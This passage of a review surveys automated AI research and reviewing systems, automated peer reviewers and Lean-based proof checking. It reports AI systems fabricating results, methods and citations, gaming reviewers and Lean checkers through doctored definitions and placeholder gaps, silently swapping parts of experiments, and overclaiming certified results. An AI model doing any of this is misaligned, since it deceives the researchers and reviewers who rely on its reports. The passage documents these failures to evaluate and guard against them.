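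Most demonstrations present a few chosen papers, but Tang, Sun and colleagues (*FARS*, 2026) published everything their system wrote. FARS, built at Analemma, has separate agents for ideas, planning, experiments and writing. The team gave it nine topics in AI research, let it explore beyond them, and streamed the run in public. In 417 hours it wrote 166 papers on 67 topics for about $186,000, or $1,120 each. The papers are short by design. Each tests one hypothesis, and a clear negative result counts as a contribution.

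The team selected 88 reviewers from 583 applicants, and 55 of those selected wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 papers between 21 March and 12 April 2026. They scored the papers on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, on which 6 is the acceptance threshold. Reviewers had each paper's code, logs and raw data, and the instructions required them to check its claims against these. The panel was not fully independent, since it included two of the system's builders. Reviewers disclosed using a language model for three quarters of the reviews, mostly to polish or summarise.

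The mean rating was 3.17, and no reviewer gave an 8 or a 10, so the highest score was 6. Sixteen papers (11.4%) averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, only 2 averaged 6. If the same share applies to the whole run, FARS wrote three or four papers at that level, for roughly $53,000 each, and someone has to find them among more than 160 others. This standard is strict, though, because a paper could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6. Reviewers gave a 6 in 17.7% of all reviews.

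Reviewers rated the papers higher for presentation, which averaged 2.46 on a scale from 1 to 4, than for soundness (2.15) or contribution (2.00). About 93% of the reviews criticised the experiments, including every review that gave an overall score of 6. The usual complaints were too few datasets, results that might not hold in other settings, missing ablations and weak baselines. Short papers have less room for experiments, but the team had told reviewers not to penalise papers for being short, and many still found too little evidence for the central claim.

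In the integrity audit, reviewers formally flagged 39 of the 140 papers (28%). About 44% of the reviews described at least one integrity problem, most often a flaw in the experimental design, such as an unfair comparison. More seriously, 21 reviews described fabricated results, 22 described invented methods or baselines, and 16 described invented citations. Reviewers could catch many of these problems because they had the code and logs.

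Formal flags appeared in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a 0 and in 2% of those that gave a 6. Tang and colleagues conclude that integrity problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. This is partly because a reviewer who finds invented numbers is unlikely to recommend acceptance. One paper that the team presents as representative received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, even though one reviewer raised integrity concerns about the underlying files. The other reviewers either missed the problem or weighed it differently.

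In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) compared six older pipelines on the same tasks. They took eight outstanding papers from the 2025 edition of ICML, another leading machine learning conference, and reduced each to a specification with its hypotheses, experimental design and key findings. Each pipeline had to write a paper from each specification. Most of the pipelines ran on GPT-4o or o3-mini, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Of the 48 attempts, 3 produced nothing and 8 produced papers too short to review. An automated review process accepted 10 of the remaining 37.

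Three researchers then reviewed each of those 10 papers, knowing that AI had written them. Average ratings for every system fell between borderline reject and reject. The reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. The rate was 100% for the only paper by a pipeline called AI Researcher and 33% for CycleResearcher, which runs no experiments. CycleResearcher's rate may be low because some of the eight topics were for position papers, which need no experiments, but it may also mean that readers cannot easily tell an invented result from a real one.

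The pipeline that used the fewest resources got better human ratings than the one that used the most, which processed 38 times as many input tokens. (A token is the unit of text that a model processes, usually a short word or part of a word.) The human and automated overall ratings correlated only weakly, at 0.29, but this figure covers only papers that the automated process had already accepted, and removing the low end of a range usually weakens a correlation.

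### Beating a published result

A research agent has a clearer goal if it starts from a published method and must improve on that method's score. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, modelled their system on a new student who receives a paper and its code from a mentor. A model such as o4-mini proposed ideas, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code. They gave the system three published papers, two of them from their own group. An automated reviewer scored the resulting papers 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers from earlier systems.

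The team and the Agents4Science reviewers found more problems than that score suggests. The risk report describes unsuitable citations, misinterpreted results and fabricated descriptions that were difficult to detect. It also warns of review-score hacking, a form of reward hacking, which means raising a proxy metric without achieving the goal it stands for.

Jr. AI Scientist makes up to 50 attempts to improve its method and stops when one beats the baseline, which can happen by luck. If none of the changes helps but each has a 5% chance of beating the baseline by luck, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts does so is 92%.

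*ScientistOne* (2026) addresses a different weakness, claims that contradict the paper's own data, with a component that checks claims against the evidence. One rejected paper, for example, reported "sub-millisecond latency" above a table that gave 7.9 milliseconds. An automated reviewer accepted 6 of ScientistOne's 15 papers, three times the rate of the best competing system. Every system in the comparison still scored lowest on soundness and highest on clarity. The reviewer most often criticized papers for lacking comparisons with published baselines or never measuring a complete system, problems that checking every number against a log does not fix.

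*ScientistTwo*, from Google Cloud AI Research, appeared in September 2026 and has the most favourable results. For each problem, the system lists the weaknesses of the best published method and generates ideas to fix them. It reproduces the published method on a small part of the data and tries its own ideas there. It drops ideas that do clearly worse, tunes the promising ones further, and tests the survivors on the full set of benchmarks. Later rounds build on records of what worked and what failed. Finally, one agent reviews the draft paper and another runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms.

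The system beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems, with an average relative improvement of 25.2%, though one very large gain can raise such an average even when most gains are small. Its papers also got higher scores from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer, than the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 or NeurIPS 2025.

Both sides of that comparison are automated scores, and ScientistTwo revises its drafts until they meet a simulated reviewer's standard. High scores from other automated reviewers may partly reflect this revision process. The Stanford reviewer also gave FARS's papers an average of 5.00, compared with 3.23 from the human panel. The benchmark gains may also be inflated by post hoc selection, because the system uses benchmark results both to improve its ideas and to choose the best one. Unless the final comparison relies on data kept out of the search,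 some of the 25.2% could be due to chance. The success rate counts all 107 problems, including the failures.

### Questions without a score to beat

Many research questions have no benchmark, so Kirgis and colleagues devised "shadow evaluations" to test agents on them. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings or remember them from training, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

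The study, dated August 2026, used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a tabular model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 spent six days on each question, with a budget of $3,000 for the model and extra GPU credits. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no scientific help.

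The graders gave the persona paper a 2 and the tabular paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both scores are clear rejections, but the engineering had gone well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the results came in, 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' early hypotheses resembled those the authors had started with, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the tabular project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model and, when they didn't work, concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their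 model budget unspent.

Over fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the graders later made. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but did not rethink the criticized data or methods, partly because the automated reviews listed fatal flaws alongside many minor ones and the agents gave them similar weight.

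Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. When the evidence went against a more marketable claim, the agents dropped it, and they supplied code to reproduce every result. The graders also considered a few minor findings interesting. In the persona project, for example, training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the low marks do not reflect only their taste, because the automated reviews made many of the same criticisms and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. The team also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents, and saw nearly all the same failures.

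### Why the results conflict

| Study | What the system had to do | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Choose and test its own hypotheses | 55 recruited reviewers with access to code and logs | 2 of 95 papers with several reviews averaged 6 out of 10 |
| Gaddipati and colleagues | Write a paper from a specification | Three researchers per paper, for the 10 that passed automated review | Borderline reject to reject |
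| *ScientistTwo* | Beat a published method | An automated reviewer | Above the average accepted paper |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open question | Authors of unpublished papers on the same questions | 2 and 1 out of 6 |

The difference in task probably explains much of the gap between the last two rows. With a benchmark, a system can find out fairly quickly whether an idea works, and a bad idea wastes little more than computing time. This suits agents that are good at engineering but poor at judging when they have enough evidence. In the open projects, the agents had to make that judgement themselves, and they decided too early that they had enough. ScientistTwo's success is therefore compatible with the two rejections. How much each matters for progress depends on how much valuable research comes with a trustworthy metric, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know this even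 for frontier AI development.

Results can also depend on who runs the test. A system's builders choose the tasks, the reviewers and often the papers, which can make the system look better than it is. Outsiders may not set the system up well enough to get its best results. Kirgis and colleagues used general-purpose software to run their agents, and many of their coauthors thought that a better set-up or model might have improved the results. The FARS team evaluated its own system, but the scores were still low. The team had decided in advance to publish all of the system's output, so the evaluation included the weak papers.

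A paper's year of publication is a poor guide to the age of the models it tests. *MLReplicate* came out in 2026, but its systems mostly ran on models more than a year old. None of the papers that AI Scientist v2 wrote for it passed the automated review, although one by the same pipeline had passed a human workshop review in 2025. The pipeline's designers had picked their best manuscripts for the workshop, and *MLReplicate* ran the pipeline on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the same pipeline could do with a current model.

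Newer models may also fail in different ways. Fabrication is a prominent complaint about the older pipelines in *MLReplicate*, whereas Opus 4.8 reported its disappointing results faithfully but fell short on judgement. Two papers are too few to establish a trend, and the August 2026 audit by Yu and colleagues still found agents that replaced parts of an experiment without saying so. If the change is real, comparing papers with their code will catch a smaller share of their flaws. Reviewers can use logs to confirm that a number is genuine, but they need to know the field to judge whether the experiment was worth running.

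Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, whereas a demonstrated ability stays relevant because later models add to it. By this reasoning, the 86 improved methods will stay relevant for longer than the two rejections, if others get the same improvements when they rerun the code. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's own September 2026 runs, swarms of agents worked on theory, and the part of their output that was checked contained no major error. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

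## Can automated reviewers tell sound work from unsound?

Human reviewers miss most of the errors that researchers plant in test manuscripts. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise three large trials, all from medicine. In one from 1998, 221 reviewers for a general medical journal found an average of two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. In another from the same year, 203 reviewers caught roughly a third of the ten major errors, and 68% did not notice that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results. In the third, from 2008, the 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, and short training packages helped only modestly.

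Human reviewers of the same manuscript also tend to disagree. Across 48 studies, two standard measures of their agreement averaged 0.34 and 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. An automated reviewer could therefore match human reviewers without being very accurate. Peer review relies on authors having already checked their own work, which may not have happened with automated research. If so, an automated reviewer that is only as good as human reviewers may let through more unsound work than human review does today.

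### Predicting a conference's decisions

Lu and colleagues tested the AI Scientist's automated reviewer by comparing its decisions with those of a real conference. The reviewer runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. It writes five reviews of each paper, each with scores, strengths, weaknesses and a provisional decision. A language model then weighs the reviews, as a senior reviewer called the area chair does at a conference, and accepts or rejects the paper.

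The test used ICLR papers because ICLR publishes its decisions. One set of 1,000 papers came from 2017 to 2024, so the decisions on them may have been in o4-mini's training data. The other set came from 2025 and was too recent to be in that data. For a human comparison, the team used the 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers.

| | Human committees | Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated reviewer, 2025 papers |
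|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers that it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers that it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the percentage of rejected papers that it also rejects. Guessing scores about 50%. The automated reviewer does as well as a second human committee on this measure, but it accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected, whereas human committees reject many papers that another committee would accept.

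That is a serious weakness if most of the papers are poor. If a conference would accept 100 out of 1,000 papers, an automated reviewer with the 2025 error rates would accept 83 of those 100 and 468 of the other 900. A second human committee would accept 48 of the 100 and 153 of the 900. Raising the automated reviewer's acceptance threshold would exclude more poor papers, but also more good ones. Given one accepted and one rejected paper from 2025, the automated reviewer ranks the accepted one higher about 65% of the time, the same as the human figure.

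Sakana AI says the reviewer matches human performance and notes that its F1 score was higher, at 0.62 compared with 0.49 for human reviewers. F1 combines the share of acceptable papers that a reviewer accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. The comparison makes the automated reviewer look better than it is, because F1 tends to rise with the share of acceptable papers in the sample, and random decisions on the same ICLR papers scored 0.47.

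Lu and colleagues then used the reviewer to score papers that the AI Scientist had written with different models, from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models got higher scores, and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation. Each data point is the average score of three or six papers. The team takes the trend as strong evidence that future versions will be much more capable, and Sakana AI calls it "a clear scaling law".

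Papers by newer models score higher with the automated reviewer, but we don't yet know whether more of them are sound. Lu and colleagues validated the reviewer on conference submissions, nearly all of which people had written. When people write papers, clear prose, full tables and careful ablations usually accompany competent work, because the same people do both. A language model can learn to produce a convincing paper before it learns to run a sound experiment. Newer models do write better code, so some of the rise in scores probably reflects better research, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone. To find out, someone would have to check papers from each model against their code and see whether the share of sound ones rises with the score.

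The evidence from later pipelines is mixed. The Stanford reviewer scored FARS's papers well above the human panel. ScientistTwo's papers, by contrast, also did well with people. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, a panel of nine rated 33 of them about as highly as accepted papers by human authors, though most of the evidence on ScientistTwo comes from its developers. Of the project's two automated reviewers, the one that was also part of the pipeline accepted 92% of the papers, while the one the developers had kept out of it accepted 72%. The second reviewer may simply be stricter, but the gap could also arise if the system had learned to produce papers that the first reviewer would accept.

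### Papers with no experiments behind them

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a system in which GPT-5 invents data, draws figures from them and writes a complete paper without running an experiment. Three slightly older OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then review it. They get only the paper, read it once and can't run code. GPT-5 works without information about the reviewers, feedback from them or hidden instructions to them in the text. A determined cheat could use all three, so the test is not a worst case.

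The team calibrated the panel on 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions and set two acceptance thresholds. At the stricter threshold, the panel accepts about the same share of real submissions as the conference did (32%). Papers that pass the looser threshold have at least an even chance of acceptance by human reviewers.

| What the writer did | Accepted at the stricter threshold | Accepted at the looser threshold |
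|---|---|---|
| Claimed very large gains over the best rival | 67% | 82% |
| Chose convenient comparisons and left out error bars | 32% | 49% |
| Added precise statistics and tidy ablations | 54% | 70% |
| Polished the presentation | 44% | 59% |
| Included a proof with a hidden gap | 35% | 54% |
| All five | 52% | 69% |

The widely quoted figure of 82% is for the most successful strategy at the looser threshold. The stricter threshold gives a more informative comparison. At that threshold, the panel accepted invented papers at least as often as real submissions, whichever strategy the writer used.

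Depending on the strategy, o3 raised integrity concerns about 26% to 51% of the papers, while the other two reviewer models did so for fewer than 9%. But o3 still gave passing scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged. A conference could fix that part fairly easily by having a person look at any flagged paper before accepting it.

Such a rule would work only if the flags were accurate. Jiang and colleagues mixed 50 fabricated papers with 50 real ones and told three models to look for fabrication. When o3 did this as part of a review, it caught 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones. With detection as its only task, it caught 98% of the fabricated papers but flagged 84% of the real ones. The other two models were right at most 56% of the time, which is close to guessing.

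The experiment included no human reviewers, so it does not show that models are easier to fool than people. Anyone who has only a PDF will struggle to tell a real number from a plausible invented one. All the models are also more than a year old. Newer reviewers may spot clumsier inventions, but they would still lack the data needed to check whether the results are real.

Honest papers can gain from presentation too. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which rhetorical rewriting changed AI reviewers' scores even though the content stayed the same. Even a small effect could matter for a pipeline that revises its drafts until a simulated reviewer approves, because rewording a paragraph can be much faster than repeating an experiment.

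### Agreement between models

Averaging several reviews reduces random variation but not errors the reviews share. The AI Scientist's five reviews come from a single model, so they probably miss many of the same flaws.

Models from different companies share mistakes as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

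effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If φ is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and if it is 1, they are worth one. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Independent judges with the same individual abilities would have reached about 94%, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is useful, but nine independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

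Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0 votes, when the models had to pick the better of two answers, so the problem isn't limited to one kind of question. But judging sentence pairs is very different from reviewing a paper, and some of the pairs divided the human annotators too, so a panel of AI reviewers at a conference may not be worth exactly two votes. Anyone using such a panel should measure the correlation between its reviewers on papers with known errors before treating their agreement as confirmation.

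### Whether a result is new

A correct result can still be an old one. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe several tests from 2026 of tools that look for earlier work:

- In a test with planted earlier claims, one search tool found every exact copy, nearly all the paraphrases and about three quarters of the results that were spread across several papers. It raised no false alarms.
- In another, 18 models received a paper and one possible earlier source and had to judge whether the paper's task, problem and method were new. Their verdicts were often right, but the passages they quoted often did not support their reasons. They did worst on methods.
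- A tool for screening mathematical results found nothing when the earlier source was missing from the collections it searched.
- On a benchmark with three million papers, models found fewer than a tenth of the hardest targets.

These tools are already good at catching restated claims. They are much less reliable when the earlier work uses different terms or is hard to find, which is probably common when a research agent unknowingly rediscovers something. When a tool finds no earlier source, its report should therefore list where it searched.

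Deciding whether a new idea is worth pursuing is even harder. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which people were more likely to select proposals that human raters considered novel, but GPT-4o, an older model, was not.

### Reviewers that redo the work

The most encouraging results come from agents that can run calculations. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 111 published computational physics papers that use quantum mechanics to calculate the properties of materials, mainly with a free program. A new agent read each paper, planned and ran the calculations, and compared its numbers with the published ones, usually within two to four hours. The agents matched 76% of 571 numerical claims to within 5%.

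The agents raised substantive concerns about 47 of the papers, or 42%, although their instructions did not ask for criticism. One paper gave an energy splitting of 571 millielectronvolts for a single layer of tungsten disulfide, a number that a reader would have had no particular reason to doubt. The agent calculated 429. Its result for a related material was within 2% of the same paper's, and laboratory measurements of the tungsten disulfide splitting lie between 400 and 410.

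Of the 88 concerns, 85 came up only after the agent had run something. Most of these appeared when a successful calculation disagreed with the paper, and others appeared while the agent was working out why a calculation had failed. The other three came from reading, including one about an adsorption energy thousands of times too large to be physically possible.

This contrast somewhat overstates the advantage of running calculations. The agents were trying to reproduce the papers and were not told to look for faults as they read. Referees had also already reviewed these papers and had presumably removed many errors that a reader can spot. Huang acknowledges this and expects reading to catch a larger share in preprints. The 42% figure is the rate at which agents raised concerns, not the rate of errors. One person classified the concerns afterwards, and some may have good answers.

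Earlier models that only read papers did poorly on a similar task. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) assembled 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model found about 21% of the errors. The test is hard, since the original referees had let all the papers through.

In a second experiment, Huang had agents examine in depth one paper on transistors a few nanometres long. People spent about a week helping to get the old simulation software working. The paper assumed that the electrical contacts had no resistance. An agent calculated that the 5-nanometre device could tolerate only about a quarter of the resistance of the best contact on record, which undermines the paper's main claim at that size. This problem is not among the 21 concerns in the journal's published reviews.

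Access to logs helps for the same reason. Gusev and Bernal Neira report a 2026 test by Olaf Willner and David Yanagizawa-Drott in which automated verifiers with execution logs caught nearly all the injected failures, but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. Most of these studies use different models and different errors, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much the extra access helps. The audit by Shah and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison because the same model did much better with the logs and code than without them.

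Agents have been less successful at reproducing research in other tests. On PRBench, a 2026 benchmark, no agent reproduced a physics paper from end to end. Huang's agents had an easier task because they chose which claims to attempt, but only 6 of the 111 papers got the top grade. Agents have improved quickly when the original code is available. The top score on the hardest CORE-Bench tasks was 21% in 2024, and a model from late 2025 reached 78%.

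### What a rerun can miss

Rerunning a paper's code is a weaker check than writing new code from the paper's description. In the image-classifier story, a rerun would have reproduced the false gain, because the unequal training times were in the code. To find that mistake, a checker has to read the settings or set up the comparison afresh. *Beyond the Text* (2026) similarly distinguishes mismatches that are visible in a paper's code from those that appear only when the code runs. FabScore, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, covers both. It uses a coding agent to read and run the code behind each reported number and to classify the number as, for example, reproducible, fabricated or impossible to verify.

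Missing files also limit what checkers can do. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that 83% of automated research systems release their code, but only 38% release random seeds and records of their runs. A robust effect should appear with other seeds, so the survey goes too far in concluding that independent re-execution is impossible without these files. But without the records, a checker can't detect whether results were selected after the fact. Time is another limit. Huang's agents needed only a few hours per paper on one workstation, while MatHarness's materials simulations took hundreds of hours.

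Even a correct calculation can lead to a wrong conclusion. Huang's agent wrote a six-page comment on the transistor paper, and a workshop reviewer later found, by reading the comment, that the agent had misinterpreted one of its own results, on vibrations in the material. Agents that reviewed 72 student research projects showed the same weakness. They reliably caught problems with code, data and technique but missed problems of interpretation and context. When an agent and a human audit checked the same 340 statistical claims, they agreed on 86%, and a third check of the disagreements found errors in the human audit as well as in the agent's work.

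## Mathematics and theory, where results can be checked

Agents and human auditors both make mistakes when they check an argument by reading it. In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking with a proof assistant, which is software that verifies formally written proofs. The best-known one in AI research is Lean. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. The kernel is short enough for people to inspect, so nobody has to trust the author of the proof.

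Human refereeing has failed on both long and short proofs. Referees could not certify a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, after years of work. A team later checked it by machine, after more than a decade of formalisation. In quantum information theory, researchers relied on a lemma from 2010 for thirteen years before someone found a gap in its proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who describe both cases, add that a newer proof of the lemma has now been verified in the proof assistant Lean.

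### What the checker guarantees

Lean guarantees that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that it expresses the claim the author meant to prove. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 minus 3 equals 0 because there are no negatives. Someone who forgets this can make a hard problem easy or a true theorem false. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. In one formalisation from the theory of gases and plasmas, a reviewer noticed that a class of functions in the theorem contained only the zero function, so the proof Lean had accepted was valid but established nothing of interest.

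Such defects are common even in the benchmarks researchers use to test AI provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. Software could certify 398 as real defects, such as theorems with counterexamples or conditions that nothing satisfies. On corrected problems, some provers' scores fell and others rose, because a defect can make a problem trivial or impossible.

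Models rewarded for passing the checker also find ways around it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 study by Paglieri, Cross and colleagues of a research swarm (many research agents working in parallel on one problem or field). In that study, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. For example, a task might ask for a proof that a certain network is connected and let the agent define "connected". If the agent's definition is true of every network, the proof takes one line and is valid.

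The other measured shortcut is easier to catch. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry", which lets an author leave a gap and fill it later. The usual test rejects any proof that contains the word. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) also listed every assumption behind each proof. They examined proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model from 2025, had written for problems from an American university competition. When the model used a tree search with 128 attempts per problem, 19 of the 44 proofs that passed the usual test still depended on the placeholder. An earlier report on the same model had traced this shortcut to a flaw in one version of Lean, where a command could leave a gap without the normal warning. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the problem to the search method, since plain sampling also produced 8 such proofs.

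Lean can print every assumption a proof relies on, so any added assumption is easy to find. The list does not reveal a doctored definition, because that changes what the theorem means without adding an assumption. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, which is far less work than reading the proof because they are usually much shorter.

Referees still have to check every step of a proof written in ordinary language. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems in June 2026, which left 39 solutions to grade. With two or three referees per solution, that means 78 to 117 reports. The referees often found that a solution gave great detail on routine steps but little on the hardest one, sometimes calling it standard or citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. A reader who checked a few steps at random would probably overrate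 such a proof.

### Screening hundreds of problems

Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left more than a thousand problems and conjectures, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tried all 700 problems that the site still listed as open in December 2025. Their research agent, Aletheia, ran on Google's Gemini Deep Think and checked its own answers in ordinary language. It flagged 212 as possibly correct. Twelve of these were too ambiguous to grade, and mathematicians graded the rest.

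| Stage | Number | Share of graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Answers flagged as possibly correct | 212 | |
| Answers graded | 200 | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 2.5% |

A proof assistant such as Lean would not have caught the 50 answers that were correct but meaningless, because it would have accepted a formal proof of the wrong version of a question. In most of these answers, Aletheia had used the wrong convention for a technical term. In others, a condition was missing from the website or from Erdős's own paper, which made the question too easy.

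Eight of the 13 meaningful answers already existed in the literature. Aletheia located five of them and rediscovered the other three. Of the five that seemed new, three solved only part of a problem. The yield of correct and apparently new answers was therefore 2.5% of the graded answers and 0.7% of the problems. The team's experts thought that none of the five deserved a paper by itself. Only one, on problem 1051, has clearly led to further work so far, with people and AI extending it into a research paper.

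*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include answers that the agent only looked up, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. As in the filtering example, the total number of problems matters less than how many results people must check for each good one. Here, they had to check 40 results for each new one.

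Checking whether an answer was already known took longer than any other part of that work. Before the final literature search, nine solutions appeared to be new. Aletheia and two other AI systems independently found the same counterexample to problem 397, and someone later recognised the problem as a variant of one from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces something from its training data without identifying the source.

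This test used a late-2025 system, and AI has since solved harder problems from the same list. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) still describes many of the AI-solved problems as obscure and solvable with small changes to known techniques. It names three exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A second group looked for problems in the literature. In *The Problem Is the Problem* (2026), by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, a system extracted about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers and used automated grading to select 77 results. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, experts reviewed only 15 of these, and one later turned out to be known. If the other 14 are sound and useful, the confirmed yield is about 0.2% of the candidate problems. The largest uncertainty comes from the 62 results that experts didn't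 review. If those are just as good, the yield would be about 1.1%.

Later searches have the same gap. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) scanned 34,890 papers related to Banach spaces, a central topic in analysis, and found 42,483 passages that seemed to state an open problem. It presents all its attempted solutions as candidates for inspection. *Bolzano* (2026) applied an automated solver to several collections of papers, but for the newest conference it reports only four results, which the team had checked carefully and the original authors had confirmed. Even the first step, deciding which problems are open, needs checking. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a stronger model reviewed 2,261 conjectures that a weaker one had labelled open and rejected 337 of them.

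Yields are much higher when a program can score each answer. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, writes code that constructs mathematical objects, and a scoring program ranks them without a human referee. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of 67 problems and matched it for 36. The 23 improvements are a yield of 34% by the first two tests, correctness and novelty. But mathematicians chose the problems and supplied the scoring. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the project, said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

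### The Purdue swarm

The screening studies began with a list of questions, but in September 2026 Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University let the agents choose their own. They gave each run a scope, from one type of quantum algorithm to a whole field of optimisation. The agents had software, full access to the machine they ran on, and a collection of papers they had mostly gathered themselves. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas and corrected no results.

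The agents' task in the main prompt was to produce substantial, original and correct contributions. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and the agents had to fix any problem it found. They were also to keep negative results and small findings, and to treat a publishable result as a milestone and continue working. Later prompts added the tasks of writing papers and proving in Lean whatever the agents thought worth proving.

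Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Thousands of agents took part over a few weeks, and a model from one company often checked the work of a model from the other. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. At the companies' usual per-token rates, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

The swarm produced 1,699 pages, containing material for 45 potential papers in five theoretical areas and eight proposals for laboratory experiments in catalysis. Only 22 of the 45 papers were complete drafts. Nine shared one long summary, and 14 existed only as notes. Most of the claims are modest, such as a sharper version of a known bound, but a few are more ambitious. In one draft, the swarm claims to disprove a published conjecture in optimisation, with a Lean proof of the main result. In another project, it claims to have found two errors in a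 posted analysis of a quantum algorithm.

Gusev and Bernal Neira do not say how much of this material they had checked when they reported no major error. They had not yet compared the Lean statements with the claims in the drafts. Agents had found all the errors known so far. In one case, the swarm reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems, but a later agent found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. After repairs, only 188 of the old bounds passed, and a new run certified 203. None of the bounds proved false, but the original claim of 269 certified bounds was too strong.

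Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate the remaining work by assuming three working days for each of the 53 items, which they think is probably too few. The total is about 160 days, or more than seven months for one person. Based on their own reading, they expect most of the material to be solid research of ordinary importance. If they are right, a few weeks of computing produced more than a typical researcher in these fields publishes in several years. The yield is still unknown, and the low rates in the Erdős study can't be used to predict it, because these models were newer and could choose questions they were able to answer.

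A random sample would settle much of this with less effort. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend such audits for claims that agents have accepted. If experts checked ten of the 53 items at random and found no major error, they could be 95% confident that no more than about a quarter of the items contained one. This assumes that the experts would catch every major error in their sample. At three days per item, the check would take 30 working days.

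### The major proofs of 2026

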